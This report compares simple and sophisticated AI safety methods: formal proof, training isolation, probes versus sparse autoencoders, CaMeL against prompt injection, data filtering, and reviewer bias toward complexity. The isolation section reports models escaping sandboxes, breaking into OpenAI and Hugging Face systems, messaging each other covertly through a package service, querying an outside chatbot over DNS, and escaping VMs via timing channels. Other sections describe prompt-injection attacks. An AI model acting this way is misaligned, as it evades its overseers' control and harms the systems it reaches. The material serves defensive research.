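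Formal proof is rare outside software and chip design, and critics take this as a sign that it is impractical. Carmakers would gain a lot from a proof that their cars never crash, but no carmaker has one. Omohundro answers that past practice is a poor guide, because AI makes attackers stronger and proofs easier to produce. He also points out that engineers can design a system to be easy to verify, instead of trying to verify an existing one.

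The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The programme aimed to build gatekeepers that check other AI systems' actions against a world model and a specification.

### Cheaper proofs

Omohundro was right about the effort that proofs require. The 180 million lines of proof that Smith attributes to Claude would have taken 22,500 person-years at the rate of the seL4 microkernel project. The comparison is crude, since the seL4 rate includes time spent designing and writing the kernel, and a line of generated proof may accomplish less than a hand-written one. Even so, the effort of producing a large proof is no longer a good reason to do without one.

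Writing a specification is a different kind of work from checking a proof that a program meets it. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. A computer would accept a proof of this, and only a person who knows what sorting is for would notice that the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

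Two conditions are enough to specify sorting, but nobody has a complete list of conditions for "do not mislead the user". A genuine photograph can mislead if the caption gives the wrong date, so checking that each part of an answer is true would not be enough. An AI system can draft a specification, but people must still read it and decide whether it describes what they want. If the draft runs to thousands of pages, it is as hard to check as a long program.

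Making proofs easier to produce helps most when the specification is short. "This program never reads outside its own memory" and "this program cannot open a network connection" each fit on one line. Proving either property could help to confine an AI system, though it would not make the system honest or well-meaning.

### Network isolation during training

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got past the controls that should have kept them offline. They got out through an internal service that supplied software packages, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other also used the package service as a message board. This account comes from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article about OpenAI's *Managing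 frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI tightened the isolation of its models after the break-in, but on 20 September another research model gained limited access to the internet. While practising a search task, it sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI gives them a stored copy of the web instead.

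If engineers removed every cable and radio link between the training computers and the outside world, a model could not send anything out, however capable it was. This is the closest equivalent in alignment to the rule for following distance, because it is just as simple and its proof would need no assumption about the model's goals.

OpenAI cannot yet remove all outside connections. Kitson reports that some monitoring and testing still needs them. The isolation therefore depends on three layers of software. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts off the whole cluster.

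Each layer can have bugs. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack the boundaries. The models used hundreds of billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Some escaped from their virtual machines through a series of bugs, and others passed messages between isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing. OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. It reported that its monitoring caught every attempt, but acknowledged that stronger models may find weaknesses nobody knows about.

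A second rule limits the damage if the isolation fails. When someone orders a halt, a central system stops the model's output within 35 seconds. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in an experiment. If the central system fails, output from frontier models also stops. The Therac-25 radiation machine lacked this kind of independent safeguard.

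The time it takes to order a stop matters as well as the time it takes to carry it out. On 20 September, the monitoring system detected the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. Nearly all the delay came before the order to stop, so carrying it out faster would hardly have helped. The job now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

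Even 35 seconds may be long for a large group of agents. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematics problem. If each took one action a second, they would take 350,000 actions before they stopped. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI is working to remove the delay.

The isolation rule covers only the first of the three stages through which OpenAI's models pass.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
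|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, OpenAI's source code and its internal messages | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever its users connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once its staff use a model for real work, the model needs the access that isolation withheld. A model could also learn bad habits while isolated and act on them after release. Isolation therefore gives developers time to test a model before it can do much damage, but it does not make the model safer to release.

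OpenAI stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training only after two incidents, although keeping dangerous software off the internet is an old precaution. This partly supports the adoption claim. But a model learning to search the web needs something to search, and building a realistic offline substitute takes work, so the delay does not show that anyone dismissed the rule as too simple.

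### Does the analogy with cars and software hold?

The argument that alignment researchers should look for simple rules relies on the success of such rules in other fields. Those rules had three advantages. People could measure the harm, engineers knew of a safe state to fall back on, and either nobody was trying to defeat the rule or engineers could say exactly what an attacker might do. The table compares three established rules with two for AI systems.

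| Rule | Can people measure the harm? | Is there a safe state? | Who might try to defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe following distance | Yes, as collisions | Yes, stopped behind the other car | Nobody, by assumption |
| Check array bounds | Yes, as accesses outside the array | Usually, a halted program | Anyone who can supply an index |
| Use a security key | Yes, as stolen logins | Yes, a refused login | The owner of a fake site |
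| Train models offline | Yes, as outside connections | Yes, halted output | The model itself |
| Do not mislead the user | Only in part | Unclear, since silence can mislead too | Users, outsiders or the model |

Some harms from AI agents are easy to recognise, such as deleting files, spending money without permission or connecting to a forbidden address. A developer can write a rule against each and count the violations. Other harms are much harder to detect, such as an agent doing safety research slightly worse than it could. The worst harms, such as an AI system permanently escaping human control, have never happened, so nobody can measure how far a rule reduces them.

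Engineers in other industries also have to plan for disasters that have not happened. They write safety cases, which are structured arguments, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adopts safety cases as a goal but acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Reactor designers, by contrast, can rely on uranium to behave the same way from year to year. AI developers can at least count near misses, such as when a model gets past one layer of isolation and is stopped by the next.

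Stopping is a safe state for a model in training. OpenAI halted training for eleven days, which delayed its work but put nobody in danger. Many other computer tasks are also safe to stop, because a program can save its earlier state and go back to it. A database, for example, can cancel a half-finished transfer so that money does not leave one account without reaching the other.

Stopping is less safe once people depend on the system. An agent that runs part of a power grid may cause a blackout if it halts, so engineers would need a tested fallback, as they do for an aircraft. Stopping also cannot undo some actions. Nobody can recall an email that contains a password, and if a model had copied itself to a stranger's computer, stopping the original would not stop the copy. A rule for such actions has to apply before the system acts, for example by requiring a person's approval.

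Agents often do harm by mistake, and a rule that blocks the deletion of a database works whether or not the agent had a reason to delete it. Simple rules can also guard against some adversaries, because what those adversaries can do is easy to describe. A bounds check prevents out-of-range access by anyone who can supply an index. A rule that an agent may email only three approved addresses is just as strong, and it limits the damage even if a prompt injection hidden in a web page has made the agent act against its user.

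A safety rule is difficult to guarantee when an AI system looks for ways around it. *Embedded Agency* warns that a system's optimisation may start to work against its designers only once it is powerful enough, so tests on weaker systems may not reveal the problem. The following-distance rule can rely on the car ahead obeying known laws of motion, but an AI system may find options that a rule's designers did not consider. The models that sent messages through hardware timing, for example, used a channel that the design of the isolation had not taken into account.

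Formal proof would help with part of this problem. A proved boundary has no bugs of the kinds its specification rules out, so a stronger model could not find one to exploit. However, the proof that seL4 keeps one application's secrets from another does not cover timing, so even a verified kernel could leave that channel open. Engineers could add a rule about timing once they knew of the channel. They could also use separate, unconnected machines, which would protect against some channels no one has listed but make the models slower and more expensive to train.

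## Experiments comparing simple and sophisticated alignment methods

Isolation limits what a model can access. Developers also want to detect what a model is doing, change how it behaves and control the knowledge it contains, and they can use simple or sophisticated methods for each. Researchers have compared the two kinds of methods in three areas: reading and steering a model's internal activity, protecting AI agents from prompt injection, and keeping dangerous knowledge out of models.

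### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each token of text into a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2 9B, a Google model used in many of these experiments, the list has 3,584 numbers. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because each helps represent many concepts.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means the property it was trained to detect is probably present. Finding the weights requires labelled examples.

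A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. This small neural network rewrites the activations h as a mixture of "features" from a much longer list, often more than 100,000, and uses only a few of them at a time. One part of the network calculates how strongly each feature is present (z), and another part rebuilds the activations from those features (ĥ). Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of features in use})$$

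The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Another language model then reads the passages where a feature is strongest and writes a label for it, such as "Byzantine Empire".

Researchers hoped these features would match the concepts the model itself uses. If so, they could look for a deception feature without first collecting examples of deception, and might find dangerous concepts nobody had thought to look for.

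### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders helped detect requests from users who want to cause harm. They expected linear probes to do well on familiar prompts and autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar ones, because they thought a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

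The training set for both kinds of classifier contained 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, text meant to get a model past its safety training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, for example because they quoted a dangerous request but asked only how many words it contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

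The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single autoencoder feature could separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training set. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

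The autoencoder lost information, which was part of the problem. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048, meaning that it ranked about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 before.

The autoencoder did contribute to the linear probe's success. One of the autoencoder's best features for telling the two groups of prompts apart seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to realise that only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final test. Otherwise the linear probe might have learned to detect questions and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

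A score of 0.999 also doesn't mean that a probe is ready for use. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks prompts, but a developer has to choose a threshold, and a threshold that works on the test prompts may raise many false alarms on others. Tsatsos's probes had this problem with benign prompts that sounded harmful.

The result holds beyond this one task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 113 classification tasks, including versions with few examples or wrong labels. Autoencoders did better on some tasks, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve the results. The simpler methods could also find accidental patterns in the data. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, lead authors Subhash and Josh describe the results as "substantially more negative" for autoencoders than the team's earlier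 ones.

The choice of baseline accounts for some of the disagreement between studies. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies. Some of the positive results came from comparing an autoencoder with a probe that read only the last token of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues added probes that read the whole text, the autoencoder's apparent advantage shrank. Dauner and colleagues found the same problem in research on driving.

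### Steering a model

Steering means changing a model's behaviour while it runs. One way is to add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. Anthropic did something similar in 2024 when it strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature and produced a chatbot that kept bringing up the bridge.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that mentioned the concept in every sentence but ignored the instruction scored 0.

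They also tested how well most of the methods could detect the same concepts in a text. The table shows averages over both models.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
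| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Prompting, here a written instruction to include the concept, was the best way to steer. Difference in means is about the simplest method that adds a vector to the activations. The vector is the difference between the average activations for texts with the concept and for texts without it. This method beat the autoencoder at both tasks. Each concept needed 144 training examples, which cost less than a cent to generate.

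Wu and colleagues found that linear probes were among the best methods they tried for detecting concepts, but the second worst for steering. A probe can detect a concept from any pattern that accompanies it, and strengthening that pattern may not make the model express the concept. A developer who has a good probe for deception therefore can't assume that subtracting the probe's direction will make the model honest.

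The autoencoder's poor detection score was largely due to its feature labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a method that counts words, without using the model's internals, scored 0.914. The concepts were apparently easy to recognise from vocabulary, so AxBench is a weak test of whether a method can find a hidden intention.

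AxBench's steering results are limited as evidence about safety because the benchmark used ordinary instructions, and nobody was trying to stop the model from including the concept. Wu and colleagues point out that jailbreaks can get around both prompting and fine-tuning. A prompt such as "do not help with weapons" might do well on a benchmark like this and still fail against a determined user.

Lamsiyah and colleagues report a similar gap on another task, getting a model to answer in a chosen language. The best difference-in-means setting scored 84.5 and the best autoencoder setting scored 42.3. The two settings acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

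### The case for autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated autoencoders because the published labels for their features were often wrong. They took posts from the Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and looked for features that matched the tags. If a feature was active in posts tagged "baseball" and in few others, they labelled it "baseball". With these labels, steering with an autoencoder came close to AxBench's score for LoRA.

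Better labels clearly help, but Jørgensen and Hansen's test was easier than Wu and colleagues'. Wu and colleagues gave each method a concept to steer towards. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches between features and tags, so they tested only concepts for which the autoencoder had a good feature. They also compared their scores with LoRA's published score on AxBench's concepts instead of running LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels and stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than in a product.

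In another defence of autoencoders, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept the negative results but dispute their relevance. They observe that autoencoders do worse than probes when the researcher already knows which concept to look for, such as whether a text mentions dogs. The probe has an advantage because the activations an autoencoder rebuilds can't contain more information than the originals. But a researcher may want to find out which qualities of a headline make people click on it. Nobody can train a probe for those qualities without already knowing them, whereas an autoencoder provides a list of candidates to check. They suggest similar uses in safety, such as finding an unexpected concept that biases a model's decisions.

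This is a good reason to keep using autoencoders, and the question-mark feature is a small example of such a discovery. But showing that autoencoders are the best tool for discovery would require comparing them with simpler ways of generating candidates, such as asking a language model to read the headlines and suggest some.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to the DeepMind test, arguing that even a perfect autoencoder might not do much better than a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers that rely on only a few concepts cope better with unfamiliar data, which is not a claim about autoencoders. He thinks interpretability is most valuable where people cannot collect the labelled data a probe needs. For example, he and his colleagues had a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and relied partly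 on gender. They removed this reliance without labelled data on gender, by reading the feature labels and switching off the features that looked related to gender.

Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. He still thinks the argument holds for harder cases, where no list of words would be enough. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it counts against autoencoders if linear probes can do it and autoencoders can't. Both points seem right. The test is fair evidence about which tool to use for monitoring today, but weaker evidence about whether autoencoders find real concepts.

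Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, came closer to testing that second question. They looked for the places where a model stores the intermediate steps of a task, such as arithmetic or a multiple-choice question. To test a candidate place, they replaced the value there with the value it would have had for a different question, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. A method trained with labels did best, while autoencoder features did no better than the raw activations.

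In their November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues recommend a supervised method, such as a probe, when researchers know which concept they want and have labelled data. They recommend autoencoders for exploring. The review also describes faults in autoencoders that would matter in a safety monitor. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. A feature can also fail on particular cases. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature activates instead. In a monitor for dangerous requests, this kind of failure would let some of those requests go undetected.

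Neither method comes with a guarantee. Barez and colleagues warn that a team might examine 30% of a model's computations, find no sign of deception and conclude that the model is honest, even though the deception is in the other 70%. A probe has the same weakness, since it is trained to detect one property and can miss it in unfamiliar text. The review describes interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

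### CaMeL and prompt injection

Prompt injection works because an AI agent that reads email can't easily tell its user's instructions from those a stranger has put in a message. One defence is a learned detector that blocks incoming text that looks like an attack. Attackers have defeated many of these detectors by adapting their text to them.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, then tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. CaMeL does not try to recognise attacks.

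Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting. His address is in the meeting notes."

1. A first language model sees only this request. It writes a short program: open the notes, extract Bob's address and the name of the document, fetch the document, and email it to the address.
2. A second language model reads the notes and extracts the address and the name. It has no tools, so it can't send or open anything.
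3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan. It labels the address as coming from the notes, and the document with the people who may read it.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a rule, for example that a document may go only to people who already have access to it. If the address fails the check, CaMeL stops or asks the user.

If an attacker has added "forward all files to this address" to the notes, the files aren't forwarded, because the plan has no such step and the second model can't add one. A cleverer attacker might replace Bob's address with their own. The plan would then run as written but with the wrong address, and the rule in step 4 would block the email.

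As in the Simplex architecture, CaMeL's guarantee does not depend on how the language models work, and it would hold even if an attacker completely controlled the second model. It does require that the interpreter has no relevant bugs, that the data is labeled correctly, and that the rules express what the user wants. CaMeL is thus a small working example of what guaranteed safe AI proposes for far larger systems.

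CaMeL's guarantee leaves out several kinds of harm. If the user asks for a summary of an email, an attacker can still make the summary false. Some information may leak through indirect signals, such as how many times a step repeats. If CaMeL asks for approval too often, users may start to approve everything, as the Therac-25 operator did when she pressed the key to continue.

AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel booking, measures usefulness and security. Each of its 629 security tests combines a task with an attack. The detector's results come from the original AgentDojo study, which used an older model, GPT-4o, so each defence needs to be compared with the same agent without that defence.

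| Defence | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned detector | 69% | 41% | About 8% succeeded, against roughly half without it |
| CaMeL | 84% | 77% | Cannot add steps to the plan or break the data rules |

The detector often mistook harmless text for an attack, so the agent failed about two fifths of the tasks it could otherwise do. With CaMeL, it failed about a twelfth of them. But CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, and it needs someone to write the rules for each tool.

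A much simpler defence also did well in the AgentDojo study. Before reading any outside text, the agent chose the tools it would need and lost access to the rest, so an agent that is only summarising email can't send any. This tool filter let through about as few attacks as the detector without reducing the number of tasks completed. The filter doesn't help when the attack needs the same tools as the task, as in the example with Bob's address. CaMeL's tracking of data is worth its extra complexity in that case.

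CaMeL suits tasks that an agent can plan in advance, but an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen normally decides each click after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) extends the design to such agents. The planner writes a complete plan, with branches for the different things that might appear on the screen, before the agent sees anything an attacker could control. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of the leading models. An attacker still can't add a step to the plan, but a fake button may lead the agent down the wrong branch. The guarantee therefore becomes weaker and reduces performance more as the task becomes less predictable.

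### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers usually try to make a finished model refuse dangerous requests or forget what it knows about a dangerous subject. If a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can undo these protections by training it further. A simpler approach is to leave the dangerous material out of the model's training from the start.

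*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A search found documents containing terms linked to biological weapons, and a learned classifier then examined those documents. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. Models trained on the filtered data did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no noticeable loss in their other abilities.

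To simulate an attack, the team then trained the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models whose makers had tried to remove the knowledge after training. Filtered models must learn the knowledge from the beginning, which takes longer than recovering knowledge that a model has only learned to suppress.

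Filtering gives no guarantee, since nobody can prove that the filter caught every relevant document or that the model can't work out what was removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous facts if they appeared in its prompt, as they might if a user supplied them or the model had a search tool. They therefore recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

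A larger test on a different subject was less encouraging. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement from one model to the next.

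The difference between the two cases probably comes from their subjects. Much of the danger in biology comes from specialised knowledge, such as how to work with a particular virus, and a developer can leave that out. Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming and on patience in finding mistakes, and a model without them would not be useful for coding. Moonshot's filter may also have been less thorough, or its more capable model may have been better at working things out for itself. The two results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

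The lower scores also mean that such models are less useful to people trying to find and repair flaws in their own software. If attackers can restore the skill with further training but most defenders don't do so, the filter could even put defenders at a disadvantage. The published scores don't show how much training that would take.

### Which simple methods won

| Task | What worked best | Is it simple? | Guarantee? | Cost in usefulness |
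|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect harmful requests | Linear probe | Yes | No | False alarms, depending on the threshold |
| Steer a cooperative model | Prompting | Yes | No | Little |
| Stop prompt injection | CaMeL | Its rules are; the whole system is not | Yes, under listed assumptions | 84% of tasks completed falls to 77%, with nearly three times the tokens |
| Withhold dangerous biology | Filtering the training data | In idea; part of the filter is learned | No | Little measured outside the filtered subject |
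| Withhold hacking skills | Filtering, with a small effect | In idea | No | Probably some loss for defenders |

Simple methods did well in most of these comparisons, which supports the claim that they are effective for alignment. But linear probes and prompting are hardly cautious rules, and neither is backed by a proof. They did better because they made better use of what people already knew, in the form of labelled examples or a plain instruction.

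Of the winning methods, only CaMeL, the most elaborate, comes with a guarantee. This is possible because a program can check exactly where an email address came from. Whether a request is harmful can't be checked this way, so test results are the only evidence that a probe for harmful requests works, even when its score is nearly perfect.

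## What researchers reward

Linear probes, prompts and filtered training data did well in experiments on language models, and simple rules have prevented many car crashes and software flaws. Researchers may still give such work too little recognition. If so, someone who solves a problem with a simple method gets worse reviews, fewer citations or less funding than someone who solves it equally well with a complicated one.

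### "Too simple" as a reason to reject a paper

Scientific conferences ask researchers to review each submitted paper and recommend whether to accept it. Much of the evidence about reviewers' objections comes from natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, because its researchers have collected and published many of the field's reviews.

Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, list about ten shortcuts that reviewers take when a paper is hard to judge. One is to object that the solution seems too simple. Reviewers picture a typical good paper as one with a sophisticated deep learning model, so a simple solution can look like too little work. Rogers and Augenstein call this reasoning "obviously flawed" because a method should be judged by whether it solves the problem. They do not count how often reviewers make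 this objection. Other shortcuts on their list can also lead reviewers to treat research on languages other than English, papers with unpolished English and completely new ideas unfairly.

Rogers and Augenstein met a related objection when reviewers were disappointed that their paper proposed nothing new. They answered that the field already knew how to improve reviewing but had not done it, and that researchers tend to value only new ideas. The same could be said of bounds checks, which programmers knew about for decades before most C++ programs used them.

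Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LazyReview*, looked for these shortcuts in 684 reviews of 476 papers. The language model GPT-4 picked out 1,776 passages that might contain one, and people with reviewing experience labelled 500 of them. The most common shortcut was asking for extra experiments without a good reason, followed by complaints about novelty and language errors. *LazyReview* gives every label for one set of 50 passages, and "too simple" appears once in that set.

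If those 50 passages were typical, the objection would appear in about 36 of the 1,776, or roughly once in every 19 reviews. This estimate is based on a single case, so the true number could be anywhere from one to about 190 (at 95% confidence).

The labels are uncertain too. Agreement between two annotators was 0.31 with the official guidelines and 0.52 after Purkayastha and colleagues added clearer descriptions and examples, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In the first round, each annotator labeled two passages "too simple", but they agreed on only one. Of the other two passages, the second annotator labeled one "not novel" and judged the other not lazy. If many complaints about novelty are really complaints about simplicity, the figure of one in 19 reviews is too low.

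This objection is hard to classify, as an example from Purkayastha and colleagues shows. A reviewer wrote that the method "really just boils down to playing with the temperature settings", which researchers usually treat as a minor choice. The reviewer had no problem with the content but doubted that it was enough for a long paper. The reviewer may have been prejudiced against a simple idea, or may have judged fairly that the paper contained only a few pages of new material.

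The passages also come only from the weaknesses section of each review. A reviewer who liked a method because it was simple would probably have said so under strengths, which the study did not cover. Purkayastha and colleagues did not examine whether the objection lowered a paper's score.

A larger count comes from the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading NLP conference, which let authors flag problems in the reviews they received. *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) reports that authors flagged 678 of 12,606 reviews, or 5.4%, for reviewing shortcuts such as "not novel", "not surprising", "too simple" and "not SOTA" (not better than the state of the art). The conference did not count "too simple" separately, so authors flagged at most 5.4% of reviews for that objection. Authors had an incentive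 to flag any unfavourable review, and comments from the people overseeing the process suggest that many complaints were not fully justified. But some authors may have received the objection and not flagged it.

The field's official guidance favours simple methods. The organisers of a large NLP conference told reviewers in 2020, without giving figures, that the papers with the simplest methods are often the most cited. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system that several NLP conferences share, advises in its guidelines that simpler solutions are preferable because they break less easily and are easier to use in practice. It now also lets authors report problems with reviews by code. Since May 2025, reviewers it judges "highly irresponsible" may lose the right to submit papers in the next cycle, but its examples are extremely short, rude or machine-written reviews, so an unfair remark about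 simplicity would probably not count. Organisers probably wrote this guidance because they had seen reviewers object to methods for being simple, but it also shows that influential people in the field reject that objection.

Simple results may also be at a disadvantage when they are submitted as short papers. Rogers and Augenstein report that at each of three conferences in 2020, the acceptance rate for short papers was about eight percentage points lower than for long ones (for example, 16.7% against 24.6%). They suspect that reviewers look for obvious room for improvement, which a short paper always has. But short papers may also be weaker on average, and the acceptance rates do not separate the two explanations.

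ACL 2023 also asked reviewers to score soundness and excitement separately. The aim was to publish any sound paper somewhere but reserve the main conference for the most exciting ones. A short rule with a correct proof could get full marks for soundness and still miss the main conference because reviewers found it dull. The rule's inventor would then get less credit, though not because of a reviewing error, since the conference limited space in its most prestigious programme openly and for a practical reason.

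### Does complexity impress people?

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether meaningless mathematics makes research look better. He paid 200 people with postgraduate degrees to read two published abstracts, one about food sharing among islanders and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rate the quality of the research from 0 to 100. He randomly chose one of the two abstracts and added a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times.

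| Field of degree | Participants | Effect of the equation on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

Overall, the meaningless equation raised ratings by almost five points. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

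The group most like AI researchers, however, showed no sign of the effect. That group had only 69 people, and the data fit anything from a loss of about six points to a gain of about three, so a weak effect remains possible. Only 12% of participants had a PhD, so most were not professional researchers. Someone who ignores a nonsensical equation might also still give a complicated but working method too much credit for the effort behind it.

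Other experiments on how people judge difficult material have had mixed results. Eriksson cites a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of behaviour more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer reported in 2006 that replacing plain words with longer ones made readers think the writer was less intelligent. Complexity can therefore lower readers' opinion of a writer, at least when it only makes the text harder to read.

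In *Simple versus Complex Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2015) reviewed 32 papers that compared simple and complex forecasting methods. None showed, on balance, that complexity made forecasts more accurate. In the 25 papers with usable figures, complexity increased forecast error by an average of 27%. Green and Armstrong suggested that complex methods remained popular because highly ranked journals prefer them and clients find them reassuring.

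The accuracy figures do not test that explanation. They suggest that simple forecasts deserved more use, but not that journals treated their inventors unfairly. Green and Armstrong had also long advocated simple forecasting, and their review introduced a journal issue on the subject, so the papers may not be typical.

Learned methods have done better since. In the M5 competition in 2020, teams predicted the sales of thousands of Walmart products. The winning method, which used machine learning, was about 22% more accurate than the best standard benchmark, an old technique called exponential smoothing. But only 7.5% of the more than 5,000 teams beat that benchmark, so a forecaster who picked a complex method at random would probably have done worse than the old technique, even though the best method was complex.

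The reasons machine learning researchers give for their work suggest that they reward performance more than complexity. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane and colleagues (2022) read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences and noted the qualities each presented as valuable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation to new cases in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Only 15% connected the work to a need in society, and one paper discussed possible harm.

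A simple method that improves performance or saves computing time would fit these values much better than a cautious rule that gives up some performance, especially if other engineers already knew the idea behind the rule. However, the study left out papers with few citations, which may have reflected the same values, so it cannot show that those values led to the citations. Its papers also date from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, before most of today's work on language models.

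### Credit for harm that did not happen

Safety rules would also be at a disadvantage even if researchers loved simple ideas, because when a rule works, nothing happens. This problem gave Repenning and Sterman (2001) the title of their article on companies that try to improve how they work, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*.

Their explanation is that skipping maintenance raises output immediately and lowers it only later. Suppose a factory's staff spend 80 hours a week on production and 20 on maintenance, and make 10 items per production hour, or 800 a week. A manager tells them to skip maintenance and produce for all 100 hours, and output rises at once to 1,000. Months later the machines have worn down, staff make only 7 items an hour, and output falls to 700. Because the increase immediately followed the order, the order seems to have worked, and the manager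 may blame the slow decline on lazy staff and push them harder. An engineer who had insisted on maintenance would have seemed to be holding back production.

Repenning and Sterman based this account on case studies of companies and a simulation, and did not measure how much credit scientists get. The idea still fits the Therac-20, whose users noticed only blown fuses while its circuits prevented overdoses. But complicated safeguards can also go without credit for what they prevent, so this lack of credit is not in itself a prejudice against simple ones.

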